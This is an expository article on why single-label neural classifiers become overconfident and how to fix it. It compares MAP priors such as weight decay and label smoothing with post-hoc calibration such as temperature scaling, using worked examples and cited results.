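# Maximum a posteriori training and calibration as remedies for overconfident single-label classifiers

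## Why a classifier trained on one label per example becomes overconfident

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, sentences or medical scans, into a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and most of these learn from examples with exactly one label each, such as "desk" for one photograph and "canoe" for the next. A network trained this way to choose exactly one class per example is a single-label classifier. It also produces a number between 0 and 1, its confidence, which users read as the probability that its choice is correct. That number is often too high, and safeguards that rely on low confidence to catch mistakes fail when the network is confident but wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes two such safeguards. A self-driving car should rely on its other sensors when its camera network cannot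 confidently detect an obstacle, and a diagnostic system should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low.

Researchers have proposed remedies at every stage of building a classifier. Some add a prior (a preference for some network weights over others) during training, and some correct the scores of a finished network. Others replace the single prediction with a distribution over predictions, or change the labels and outputs. These remedies serve two goals that are easy to confuse. One is to lower excessive confidence in a single class, and the other is to represent several classes that are present at once, as in a photograph of a desk with a monitor on it. A method can lower a network's confidence in "desk" without enabling it to indicate that the monitor is there too.

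### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

For each class, the last layer of the network computes a raw score, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

probability of class k = exp(logit of k) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

If the logits for desk, monitor and lamp are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts "desk" with a confidence of 0.67. Doubling all three logits keeps the ranking the same but raises the confidence to 0.87. Adding 10 to all three changes nothing, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Strong evidence for both a desk and a monitor can therefore produce the same output as weak evidence for both. And because the probabilities always sum to one,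 raising the probability of "monitor" lowers the combined probability of the other classes.

A network is usually trained by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If the examples are independent, the probability of all the labels together is the product of the softmax probabilities the network assigns to each example's label. The negative logarithm of this product is a sum of terms of the form −log(probability of the label). This sum is the cross-entropy loss, so minimising it is the same as maximising the likelihood. The procedure returns one set of weights. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) stresses that it gives no estimate of how far the resulting predictions might vary.

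Cross-entropy combines a prediction's correctness and its confidence in a single number. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) illustrates this with two classes. If the correct class gets a probability of 0.49, the prediction is wrong and the loss is 0.71, while at 0.51 the prediction is right and the loss is still 0.67. A confident correct prediction, with 0.99 on the correct class, has a loss of only 0.01, and a confident mistake, with 0.01 on the correct class, has a loss of 4.6. Correcting a mistake can therefore reduce the loss by as little as 0.04, while raising the probability of the correct class from 0.51 to 0.99 reduces it by 0.66 without changing the decision.

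### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups predictions with similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the predictions.

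Suppose a network classifies 100 photographs. For 70 of them its average confidence is 0.95, and 56 of these predictions are correct, an accuracy of 0.80. For the other 30 its average confidence is 0.60, and 21 are correct, an accuracy of 0.70. Then

ECE = 0.7 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.105 + 0.030 = 0.135

The network is overconfident on the large group and underconfident on the small one, and the ECE adds the two errors together, so a high ECE alone does not show that a network is overconfident. The ECE also uses only the class the network ranks highest, and it depends on what counts as "correct", which for most benchmarks means matching the single recorded label.

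### Co-occurring, ambiguous and unfamiliar examples

Low confidence in any one class can be sensible for different reasons. One is that several classes co-occur, meaning that all of them are true of the same example. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) shows a photograph labelled "desk" from ImageNet, a 1,000-class dataset that has long been the standard benchmark in the field. The labels "screen", "monitor" and "coffee mug" would be just as correct, and nobody who looks at the picture would doubt any of them. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that desks, monitors, keyboards and desktop computers often appear together, though ImageNet treats them as separate classes.

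The other photograph is labelled "lake shore", but it could also show a seashore, because nothing in the frame shows whether the water is a lake or a sea. This is an ambiguous example, meaning that it has one correct class but the available evidence does not determine which. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) give the example of a handwritten digit somewhere between a 1 and a 7.

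An unfamiliar example is of a kind absent from the training data, such as a picture of clothing shown to a network trained only on digits. Sensoy and colleagues show how a standard network can fail on such examples by slowly rotating an image of the digit 1. The network confidently classifies the image as a 7 between 70 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees.

The distinction between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs matters in practice. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on handwritten digits, including some ambiguous ones, and measured the entropy of the softmax output (how evenly it spreads probability over the classes). Entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be, but took arbitrary values for unfamiliar images of clothing. In a simpler test with five networks trained on the same data, the same unfamiliar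 input could produce low entropy in one network and high entropy in another. As the training set grew, the networks' internal measure of familiarity rose, but entropy stayed roughly constant because more examples do not make an ambiguous digit clearer.

Detectors can also fail in the opposite direction. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, a 2022 comparison of such detectors, found three that recognised unfamiliar inputs well but missed ambiguous ones. Softmax confidence can still help identify unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues report that it separates familiar from unfamiliar images with a score of 75% to 99%, where guessing would score 50%, and that purpose-built modifications typically add only 1 to 5 points. Their test sets contained few ambiguous images, which probably explains much of the contrast with the result of Mukhoti and colleagues, because low confidence is a better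 sign of unfamiliarity when little else can cause it. These digit and clothing images show one object each, so the experiments do not test co-occurring classes.

### The best softmax output with unlimited data

Some of the difficulty with co-occurring classes would remain even with unlimited data. We can imagine a network flexible enough to give any output for any photograph, and an unlimited number of annotators who each write one label per photograph. The average loss on a photograph is then −Σ p log q, summed over the classes, where p is the share of annotators who write each label (the annotator distribution) and q is the softmax output.

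*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) derives how training with this loss changes the logits. For a single label, the slope of the loss with respect to a class's logit is q − 1 for the labelled class and q for every other class, where q is the probability the network gives that class. Averaged over the annotators, the slope is q − p, where p is the share of annotators who choose the class. Training therefore lowers the logit for "desk" if the network gives "desk" more probability than the share of annotators who write it, and raises the logit if the network gives it less. These changes stop only when q equals p for every class. Guo and colleagues cite the same fact as the standard result that, on average, only the true distribution of labels minimises the loss.

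Now take a photograph that always shows both a desk and a monitor, and suppose that 60% of annotators write "desk" and 40% write "monitor". With q as the probability of "desk", the average loss is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The loss has slope −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.6, so the ideal output is 0.6 for "desk" and 0.4 for "monitor". A difference of about 0.41 between the two logits produces this output. The loss is 0.67 at q = 0.6, 0.98 at q = 0.9 and 1.85 at q = 0.99, so overconfidence raises the loss substantially when the labels vary.

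In a different photograph, a single object is half hidden behind a curtain. It is a desk with probability 0.6 and a monitor with probability 0.4, and the annotators' labels split in the same proportions.

| | Desk and monitor, both visible | One object, half hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that annotators write | 60% "desk", 40% "monitor" | 60% "desk", 40% "monitor" |
| Ideal softmax output | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
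| Truth about presence | 1 and 1 | either 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 |

The two ideal outputs are identical because the loss depends only on the labels, and the labels are identical. More data or a larger network would not make the outputs differ. A softmax could not give the correct probabilities for the first photograph anyway, because its outputs must sum to 1 and the correct probabilities, 1 for each object, sum to 2. Sigmoid outputs, which give each class its own probability without constraining the total, could do so if the labels recorded both objects. A calibration test would not reveal the problem either. The prediction "desk" with confidence 0.6 matches 60% of the labels, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. If either object counted as a correct answer, the same prediction would always be right, and the network would look underconfident by 0.4.

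The softmax therefore learns how often the labelling process assigns each class name, which can differ from what the picture shows. In ImageNet, the single label typically comes from the search query that retrieved the photograph, but *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) finds that a third of the validation images deserve several labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) shows a picture labelled "monitor" that also contains a desk, a keyboard, a mouse and a lamp; a very similar scene could have been labelled "desk". In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), most annotators named a main object other than the official label for 650 of 2,156 images with several objects.

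### Why confidence keeps growing on finite data

With unlimited labels, the best output for the photograph of the desk and monitor is 0.6, which is not overconfident. But real training sets are finite, and most have only one label per photograph. If a photograph's only label is "desk", the share of its labels that read "desk" is 1, so the target is also 1 under the rule that q should equal p. The softmax can approach 1 but can't reach it with finite logits.

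The margin m is the logit of the labelled class minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)). At m = 0, the labelled class has probability 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. At m = 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. At m = 5, they are 0.993 and 0.007, and at m = 10 the probability is 0.99995. Any positive margin guarantees that the example is classified correctly, but increasing the margin further still lowers the loss. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its last-layer weights by a constant greater than one reduces the loss further.

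*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that if some set of weights lets a linear classifier label every training example correctly, no finite weights minimize the cross-entropy, so the size of the weights grows towards infinity during training. Their direction converges, so late training changes the classifier's confidence far more than its decisions.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) show in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that noisy labels do not prevent this if the classifier has at least as many effective parameters as there are training examples. Such a classifier can almost surely fit every label, including the random ones. In the desk-and-monitor photographs, it can use incidental details, such as the grain of the wood or the angle of the lamp, to separate the pictures that happened to be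 labelled "desk" from those that happened to be labelled "monitor". It then drives its confidence in each label towards 1. Wu and colleagues prove that, at convergence, the gap between predicted and true probabilities does not vanish and the expected loss on new data is unbounded. Stopping training at the right moment avoids both problems. Their theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and a stopping time chosen with knowledge of the true weights, so it establishes the mechanism but does not provide a practical method.

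An experiment by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh comes close to isolating this cause in a real network. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs for which many people each supplied a label, and trained on one label per photograph, drawn at random from the human answers. When they drew a fresh label for every pass through the data, the loss against the full spread of human answers was 0.503. When they kept each label for 5, 10 or 50 passes, the loss rose to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669. The human answers stayed the same, but the network had longer to fit each draw. Ordinary single-label training keeps the same draw for every pass.

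Guo and colleagues observed the same process in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Later in training, the network's predicted probabilities for test images got worse, as measured by cross-entropy, while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. This partly explains why developers who select for accuracy end up with overconfident networks.

How far the logits grow depends on weight decay and the choice of loss. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, tracked the margin in small networks that learned arithmetic on remainders. It kept rising long after the networks had memorised the training set. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights that amounts to a prior, the margin levelled off at around 18, where all the wrong classes together receive a probability of about one in a hundred million. Without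 weight decay it continued to climb. Extreme confidence does no harm in arithmetic, which has one right answer, but training encourages the same confidence when the label is one of several that an annotator might have written. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that logits in a small image network were about 15 times as large under cross-entropy as under squared error.

Memorisation may not be the only cause of overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a result by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, tends to be overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters. This is consistent with the analysis of unlimited data, because a large dataset is still finite, but it suggests that shrinking the network would not remove the problem entirely.

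### How overconfident current networks are

Concern about overconfidence dates largely from Guo and colleagues, who found that a 5-layer network of 1990s design was well calibrated on CIFAR-100, while their 110-layer network was far more confident than accurate. Recent evidence is more mixed, but *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) still finds that the probabilities of networks trained with cross-entropy sharpen early and stay sharp, and that accuracy on test images falls well below average confidence.

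Networks first trained on very large image collections can be underconfident instead of overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older designs with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and found this pattern in the newer ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had a lower ECE of 0.038. They suspect the causes are the scale of the initial training, the heavy use of altered images and restraints on the weights, but they did not test these factors separately.

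This underconfidence is only partly reassuring, because confidence rises relative to accuracy when the test images differ from the training images. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, the ECE of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while that of the newer ones fell by 0.022 to 0.037 because the shift cancelled part of their initial underconfidence. The newer networks' advantage also shrank on images other than web photographs. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to images of skin lesions and then degraded the images, calibration error again grew along with classification error in both old and new designs.

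All the ImageNet figures count a prediction as correct only if it matches the image's single label. A network that predicts "monitor" for a photograph labeled "desk" is marked wrong. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the standard correction methods also assume a single correct label. With the fuller labels of Volkov and colleagues, the measured accuracy of ordinary supervised networks rises by up to 1.2%. If a network is already underconfident, higher accuracy at the same confidence widens the gap between the two.

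## The case for a prior: maximum a posteriori training

When a network can fit every training label, maximum likelihood has no finite solution. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training has one even then because it uses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights. The developer chooses the prior before training, usually so that very large weights are improbable. Training then looks for weights that fit the labels well and are also probable under the prior.

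By Bayes' rule, the probability of the weights w given the data is proportional to the likelihood multiplied by the prior. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(w | data) = log p(data | w) + log p(w) + constant

MAP training maximises the right-hand side. The first term is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so MAP training minimises the cross-entropy minus the log-prior. If the prior is flat, the log-prior is constant and MAP training is the same as maximum likelihood training. Both return one set of weights, whereas fuller Bayesian methods average the predictions of many sets. MAP training differs from a MAP layer, which applies Bayes' rule to the logits of a trained network.

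### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

Suppose the prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². The density of one weight is proportional to exp(−w²/2s²), and its logarithm is −w²/2s² plus a constant. MAP training therefore minimises

cross-entropy summed over the examples + (1/2s²) × sum of the squared weights

The second term is weight decay, which most developers already use. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, point out that standard training with weight decay is exactly MAP estimation. Many of the overconfident networks in the literature were therefore already trained with MAP, so the practical question is how strong the prior should be and what it should apply to.

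The penalty guarantees a finite solution. If all weights are zero, the network gives each of K classes the probability 1/K, so the cross-entropy over N examples is N log K and the penalty is zero. Any weights whose penalty exceeds N log K have a higher total loss than this. The best weights must therefore have a sum of squares of at most 2s²N log K, and a continuous loss has a minimum within such a bounded region. The argument holds for deep networks as well as linear ones. But a finite solution can still be extremely confident, as it was in the arithmetic networks that Barron and colleagues trained with weight decay.

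### How the prior sets the confidence

The smallest possible classifier shows where the confidence comes from. It has one weight w and gives an input x the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) of being positive. The training set consists of a positive example at x = +1 and a negative example at x = −1. Each example contributes log(1 + e^(−w)) to the loss, so MAP training minimises

2 log(1 + e^(−w)) + w²/2s²

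Setting the slope to zero gives w(1 + e^w) = 2s². Without the penalty, the loss falls for as long as w grows. With it, the solution depends on the prior variance:

| Prior variance s² | Weight w | Confidence in each training label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 2.13 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| Flat prior (maximum likelihood) | no finite solution | approaches 1 |

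All these classifiers make the same decisions from the same data. They differ only in confidence, entirely because of the prior. Two examples are too few to determine whether 0.66 or 0.98 is right, so the developer needs some other reason to prefer one prior variance over another.

In principle that reason is a belief about plausible weights, but few people have beliefs about the individual weights of an image network. In practice developers try several strengths and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, searched for a weight-decay setting between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹ in their image experiments. The held-out data therefore largely determine the strength, which in theory the prior belief would set. The choice of score matters too. Every classifier in the table has the same accuracy, so choosing by accuracy would not rule out a confidence of 0.98.

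### Label smoothing as a prior on the predictions

Weight decay affects confidence only indirectly, through the weights. A prior can also apply to the predicted probabilities. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2020) derives the common technique of label smoothing from such a prior.

The derivation uses the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. It has a parameter a for each class, and its density is proportional to the product of the class probabilities, each raised to the power a − 1 for its class. If every parameter is 1, the density is flat. If the parameters are equal and above 1, it peaks where all classes have the same probability.

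Let z be the list of probabilities that the network predicts for one photograph, and set every parameter to 1 + b/K. The MAP loss for that photograph is then

−log z(labelled class) − (b/K) × sum over all classes of log z(class)

Dividing by 1 + b gives ordinary cross-entropy with a softened target. Let e = b/(1 + b). The target is e/K for each unlabelled class and 1 − e + e/K for the labelled one. Training towards this target is called label smoothing. With three classes and e = 0.1, the target is 0.933 for the labelled class and 0.033 for each of the others. The best logits are now finite, and the labelled class's logit is 3.3 above the rest. With 1,000 classes and the same e, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001, and the best gap is 9.1.

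The derivation assumes that the prior is the same for every photograph. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) make the same assumption when they restate the result for language models in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. The derivation also treats each photograph's probabilities as free to take any value, but one network produces them all. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore describe training as an approximation to the separate MAP answer for each photograph, and the network can use information from similar photographs.

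Label smoothing and weight decay have different effects on a classifier's solution. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, using a linear classifier with squared error, where exact formulas exist. Label smoothing multiplies the whole solution by a constant below one. Adding random noise to the inputs amounts to weight decay in this model, because it adds a penalty on the squared weights. Using both generally gives solutions that neither can produce alone at any setting. Hanselle and colleagues warn that such relationships can change with the loss and the type of model.

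### The confidence penalty

A close relative of label smoothing is the confidence penalty, which rewards predictions with high entropy by subtracting a multiple of the entropy from the loss. The two methods differ in how they measure the distance between a prediction and the uniform distribution, in which all classes are equally probable. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) gives label smoothing in this form, and rewriting the entropy gives the matching form for the confidence penalty. Up to constants, the two losses are:

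- label smoothing: cross-entropy + b × KL(uniform ‖ prediction)
- confidence penalty: cross-entropy + b × KL(prediction ‖ uniform)

The divergence in label smoothing grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. The divergence in the confidence penalty never exceeds log K, so it does little to stop very confident predictions when b is small. For one labelled example with three classes and b = 0.1, the best probability for the labelled class is 0.94 under label smoothing and 0.9999 under the confidence penalty. At b = 1, the probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.68.

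The confidence penalty also corresponds to a prior, with a density proportional to exp(b × entropy). Neither prior distinguishes one unlabelled class from another, which matters when a photograph contains more than one object.

### A desk, a monitor and a zebra

Consider a photograph of a desk with a monitor on it, and a classifier with the three classes "desk", "monitor" and "zebra". If the probabilities are free to take any values, the MAP answer under a Dirichlet prior has a simple form, which Zhang and Sabuncu give:

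probability of a class = (number of labels for it + a − 1) / (the same quantity summed over all classes)

When every parameter a equals 2, the prior has the same effect as one extra label for each class. The table shows the results in the order desk, monitor, zebra.

| Labels for the photograph | Maximum likelihood | MAP, all parameters 2 | Truth about presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "desk" | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 1, 0 |
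| 60 "desk", 40 "monitor" | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.59, 0.40, 0.01 | 1, 1, 0 |

With one label, the prior halves the confidence in "desk" and splits the probability it removes equally between "monitor", which is present, and "zebra", which is not. This prior is much stronger than usual and corresponds to label smoothing with e = 0.75. A weaker prior would move less probability but would still split it equally. With 100 labels, "monitor" gets a probability of 0.40 because 40 annotators wrote the word, and the prior's main effect is to give "zebra" 1%.

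No Dirichlet prior can produce the answer 1, 1, 0, because the distribution covers only lists that sum to one. A prior on the weights of a softmax network cannot produce it either, because the network's outputs sum to one whatever the weights are. A prior about which labels tend to occur together would need outputs that can represent more than one label at once.

Within that constraint, a prior suited to the photograph can at least rank the classes better. With parameters of 2 for "desk", 2 for "monitor" and 1 for "zebra", a single "desk" label gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Zhang and Sabuncu obtain such priors by self-distillation. They train a network as usual and use its predictions as part of the targets for a second network of the same design. If similar photographs in the training set were labeled "monitor", the first network may give "monitor" more probability than "zebra".

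Uniform smoothing tends to destroy this kind of information. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that networks trained with label smoothing make worse teachers for other networks, even when smoothing improves their own accuracy. The paper attributes this to smoothing erasing the information in the relative sizes of the logits. The difference between the logits for "monitor" and "zebra" in the desk photograph is an example of this information.

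When each image has one label, much of what can be inferred about its true class must come from assumptions, because the label can't supply information missing from the prior. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) examines how much one can infer about true classes from labels that may be wrong. In one of its examples, the labels for an image with three possible classes come out in the proportions 25%, 45% and 30%. These proportions fit true class probabilities of 18%, 59% and 23%, but they also fit 13%, 70% and 17% if the annotators made a different pattern of mistakes. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro show that, without further assumptions, determining the true class probabilities for C classes requires at least 2C − 1 labels per image, which is 5 for three classes and 1,999 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their model assumes one true class per image,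 so it does not cover the desk and monitor, where neither label is a mistake.

### How the prior fades as data grow

Suppose the one-weight classifier's training set contains n copies of each example. The solution then satisfies w(1 + e^w) = 2ns², so multiplying the data by n has the same effect as multiplying the prior variance by n. With a variance of 1, the confidence is 0.66 for one copy, 0.98 for 100 copies and 0.9996 for 10,000. Confidence rises because the log-likelihood has a term for every example, while the log-prior stays the same size.

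The prior's influence fades as training data grows, which is often desirable. If 10,000 examples agree, high confidence is reasonable, and if the labels for identical inputs split 60 to 40, the predicted probability settles near 0.6 with or without a prior. The fading is harmful when a network is flexible enough to memorise the single label each photograph has. Each new photograph then adds a term to the training objective that rewards confidence in its label, so a fixed prior does less and less to limit that confidence.

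The usual way of setting weight decay partly hides this effect. Developers normally average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, and they often keep the same penalty coefficient when the dataset grows. With N examples, a coefficient of c on half the sum of squared weights corresponds to a prior variance of 1/(Nc). If c = 0.0005, the variance is 0.04 with 50,000 examples and 0.0004 with 5 million. The penalty stays equally strong relative to the data, but only because the supposed prior belief becomes narrower as the dataset grows.

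Label smoothing differs because its prior applies once to every photograph, so the prior weakens with more labels per photograph but not with more photographs. In the table above, the prior moves the probability of "desk" by 0.5 with one label and by less than 0.01 with 100.

### Dependence on the parameterisation

The MAP answer also depends on the scale used to measure the unknown quantity. Suppose an event with unknown probability p has happened in the only trial so far, and every value of p was equally plausible beforehand. After the trial, the density of p is proportional to p, which is highest at p = 1, so the MAP answer is that the event is certain.

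One can describe the same problem with the log-odds, h = log(p/(1 − p)), the scale used for logits. Changing the scale multiplies the density by the rate at which p changes with h, which is p(1 − p). The density becomes proportional to p²(1 − p), which peaks at p = 2/3. The peak moves because a density measures probability per unit of length, and the new scale stretches some regions more than others. The data and beliefs stay the same, and so does the probability that p lies in any given range. The mean of p is 2/3 on either scale.

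The same thing happens in the three-class example. On the probability scale, a flat Dirichlet prior adds nothing, so one "desk" label gives probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. On the logit scale, the same prior gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, as parameters of 2 did before. A prior can therefore pull the estimate toward equal probabilities on one scale and have no effect on another, which weakens any claim that a particular amount of smoothing expresses a real belief.

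Qiu and colleagues show that the MAP answer for a trained model can depend heavily on how its weights are parameterised. When they replaced each weight of a linear model with its inverse and converted the prior correctly, the preference for small weights disappeared and the fitted curve became less smooth. A more contrived change of scale can make any chosen set of weights the MAP answer, whatever the data. They acknowledge, however, that nobody changes the parameterisation during training, and that developers have refined their methods around the standard one. Weight decay can therefore still be a useful penalty, but its success does not show that the underlying Gaussian prior is the right one.

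### Function-space MAP

One response is to look for the most probable function from inputs to outputs instead of the most probable weights. In the version of Qiu and colleagues, training maximises

log-likelihood + log p(w) − ½ log det J(w)

The matrix J measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in each weight, averaged over a set of inputs that the developer must choose. The added term corrects for the stretching that occurs in converting weights into functions, so the answer no longer depends on how one writes down the weights, though it does depend on the chosen inputs.

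In its exact form, this objective fails for most neural networks. When two hidden units have identical weights, they are interchangeable and the determinant of J is zero. The density is then infinite regardless of the data, so the "most probable" function may have nothing to do with the training labels. The full calculation also takes too much computation for large networks. Qiu and colleagues therefore use an approximation called L-MAP. At each training step, it adds a little random noise to the weights, measures how much the outputs change on the chosen inputs, and adds this change to the loss as a penalty. L-MAP takes little computation and avoids the infinite densities, but it loses the exact independence from the parameterisation that motivated the method.

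*Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023) takes a more direct approach, keeping the Gaussian prior on the weights and adding a prior under which the logits are probably close to zero on a set of additional images, so that the predictions there are nearly uniform. For a network trained on ten classes of small photographs (CIFAR-10), the additional images might be those of CIFAR-100. This prior suits unfamiliar examples, where nearly uniform predictions make sense. But in a photograph of a desk and monitor, it would again raise the probability of every unlabelled class, including the zebra.

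### Measured effects on calibration

There is good evidence that priors can improve calibration, though no single experiment compares weight decay, label smoothing and function-space MAP under the same conditions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned language models with and without label smoothing (e = 0.1) and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Hanselle and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with several methods, gave each method the same tuning budget, and tested the trained networks on artificially corrupted images. Qiu and colleagues compared L-MAP with ordinary weight decay after tuning both.

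| Comparison | Test | ECE without → with | Accuracy without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing (Huang and colleagues) | LLaMA3-8B on MMLU questions | 0.050 → 0.012 | 65.1% → 64.6% |
| Label smoothing (Huang and colleagues) | Gemma2-2B on MMLU questions | 0.341 → 0.020 | 53.3% → 53.1% |
| Label smoothing (Hanselle and colleagues) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.159 → 0.140 | 74.9% → 74.2% |
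| L-MAP instead of weight decay alone (Qiu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.025 → 0.012 | 95.4% → 95.5% |
| L-MAP instead of weight decay alone (Qiu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10.1, newly collected images | 0.062 → 0.041 | 89.2% → 89.2% |
| L-MAP instead of weight decay alone (Qiu and colleagues) | FashionMNIST, images of clothing | 0.040 → 0.042 | 93.9% → 93.9% |

The language-model rows are for models fine-tuned on the Tulu3 instruction dataset. The gains there are large and come with almost no loss of accuracy, but they depend on the model starting out overconfident. Label smoothing moves predictions towards the uniform distribution, so it can't correct underconfidence. Huang and colleagues found much smaller gains in the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA3 than in the 8-billion version. They attribute this to the small models' limited ability to concentrate probability on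 one word out of a very large vocabulary. Label smoothing also calls for caution with the newer image networks that Hekler and colleagues found to be underconfident on ImageNet.

On corrupted images, label smoothing helped less than some alternatives. With settings tuned on clean images, Hanselle and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.107 for Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. When they tuned on other types of corruption instead, the ECE was 0.113 for label smoothing and 0.098 for Mixup. A smoothing strength that suits clean images can therefore be wrong for the images a network is later used on.

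On CIFAR-10, L-MAP's ECE fell steadily as the number of additional images used at each step increased, from 0.022 with 8 images to 0.012 with 256, and using 512 brought no further gain. The FashionMNIST results did not show this improvement. The evidence for weight decay itself is less direct, because these experiments mostly use it as the baseline. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* cites Joo and Chung (2020) as evidence that explicit penalties help calibration, and reports a lower ECE for its own method than for MAP training with a prior on the weights alone.

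Zhang and Sabuncu come closest to testing whether it matters where the prior moves the probability. They compared label smoothing with self-distillation on three image datasets, adjusting both to give the labelled class an average target of about 0.85. Both lowered the ECE relative to plain cross-entropy, and self-distillation generally lowered it further. Targets that vary between images therefore seem to work better than uniform ones of the same average strength, though they did not fully tune either method. Part of the benefit may come from varying the confidence in the labelled class, since a simpler scheme that did only this also improved calibration.

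None of these experiments tests co-occurring classes. The language-model questions have one right answer, the CIFAR and FashionMNIST images each show one main object, and Zhang and Sabuncu score each prediction against a single label. *probly*, a broader benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), compares predictions with the spread of human answers on CIFAR-10H. But those answers are proportions that sum to one, so even a perfect match would not show whether a network can indicate that two objects are both present.

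## The case for correcting scores after training

A developer has to set the strength of a prior before knowing how confident the trained network will be. With post-hoc calibration, the developer trains the network in the usual way, freezes its weights, compares its confidence with its accuracy on new labelled examples, and fits a small function to correct its scores. This also works on networks that someone else trained. Unlike label smoothing, it can raise confidence as well as lower it.

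In *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) describe these methods as ways to estimate a classifier's calibration map, which gives the share of correct predictions at each level of confidence. If a network is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, its map sends 0.9 to 0.7. Nobody can measure the map directly, because very few examples share exactly the same confidence, so each method assumes something about the map's shape and fits the rest to data.

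### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling makes the strongest assumption, that a single number can correct every prediction. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled examples, the calibration set, that played no part in training the weights.
2. Run the frozen network on them and record the logits.
3. Find the number T, the temperature, for which the softmax of the logits divided by T has the lowest cross-entropy on the labels.
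4. Divide all future logits by T before applying the softmax.

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

Let a = 1/T, where T is the temperature. The loss on one example is −a × (logit of the labelled class) + log(sum of exp(a × logit)). Its slope with respect to a is the average of the logits, weighted by the softmax probabilities, minus the logit of the labelled class. Because the loss is convex in a, the best temperature is the one at which the weighted average logit and the labelled class's logit have the same mean over the calibration set.

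Suppose there are two classes, the logits are always 4 and 0, and the class with the higher logit is correct for 80% of the calibration set. The uncorrected confidence is 0.98. Fitting T makes the average logit of the labelled class equal to the average logit weighted by the corrected probabilities. The first is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the second is 4 times the corrected confidence, so the corrected confidence is 0.8 and T is 4/log 4, or about 2.9. If the network were right 99% of the time, the same calculation would give T = 0.87, and the correction would raise its confidence.

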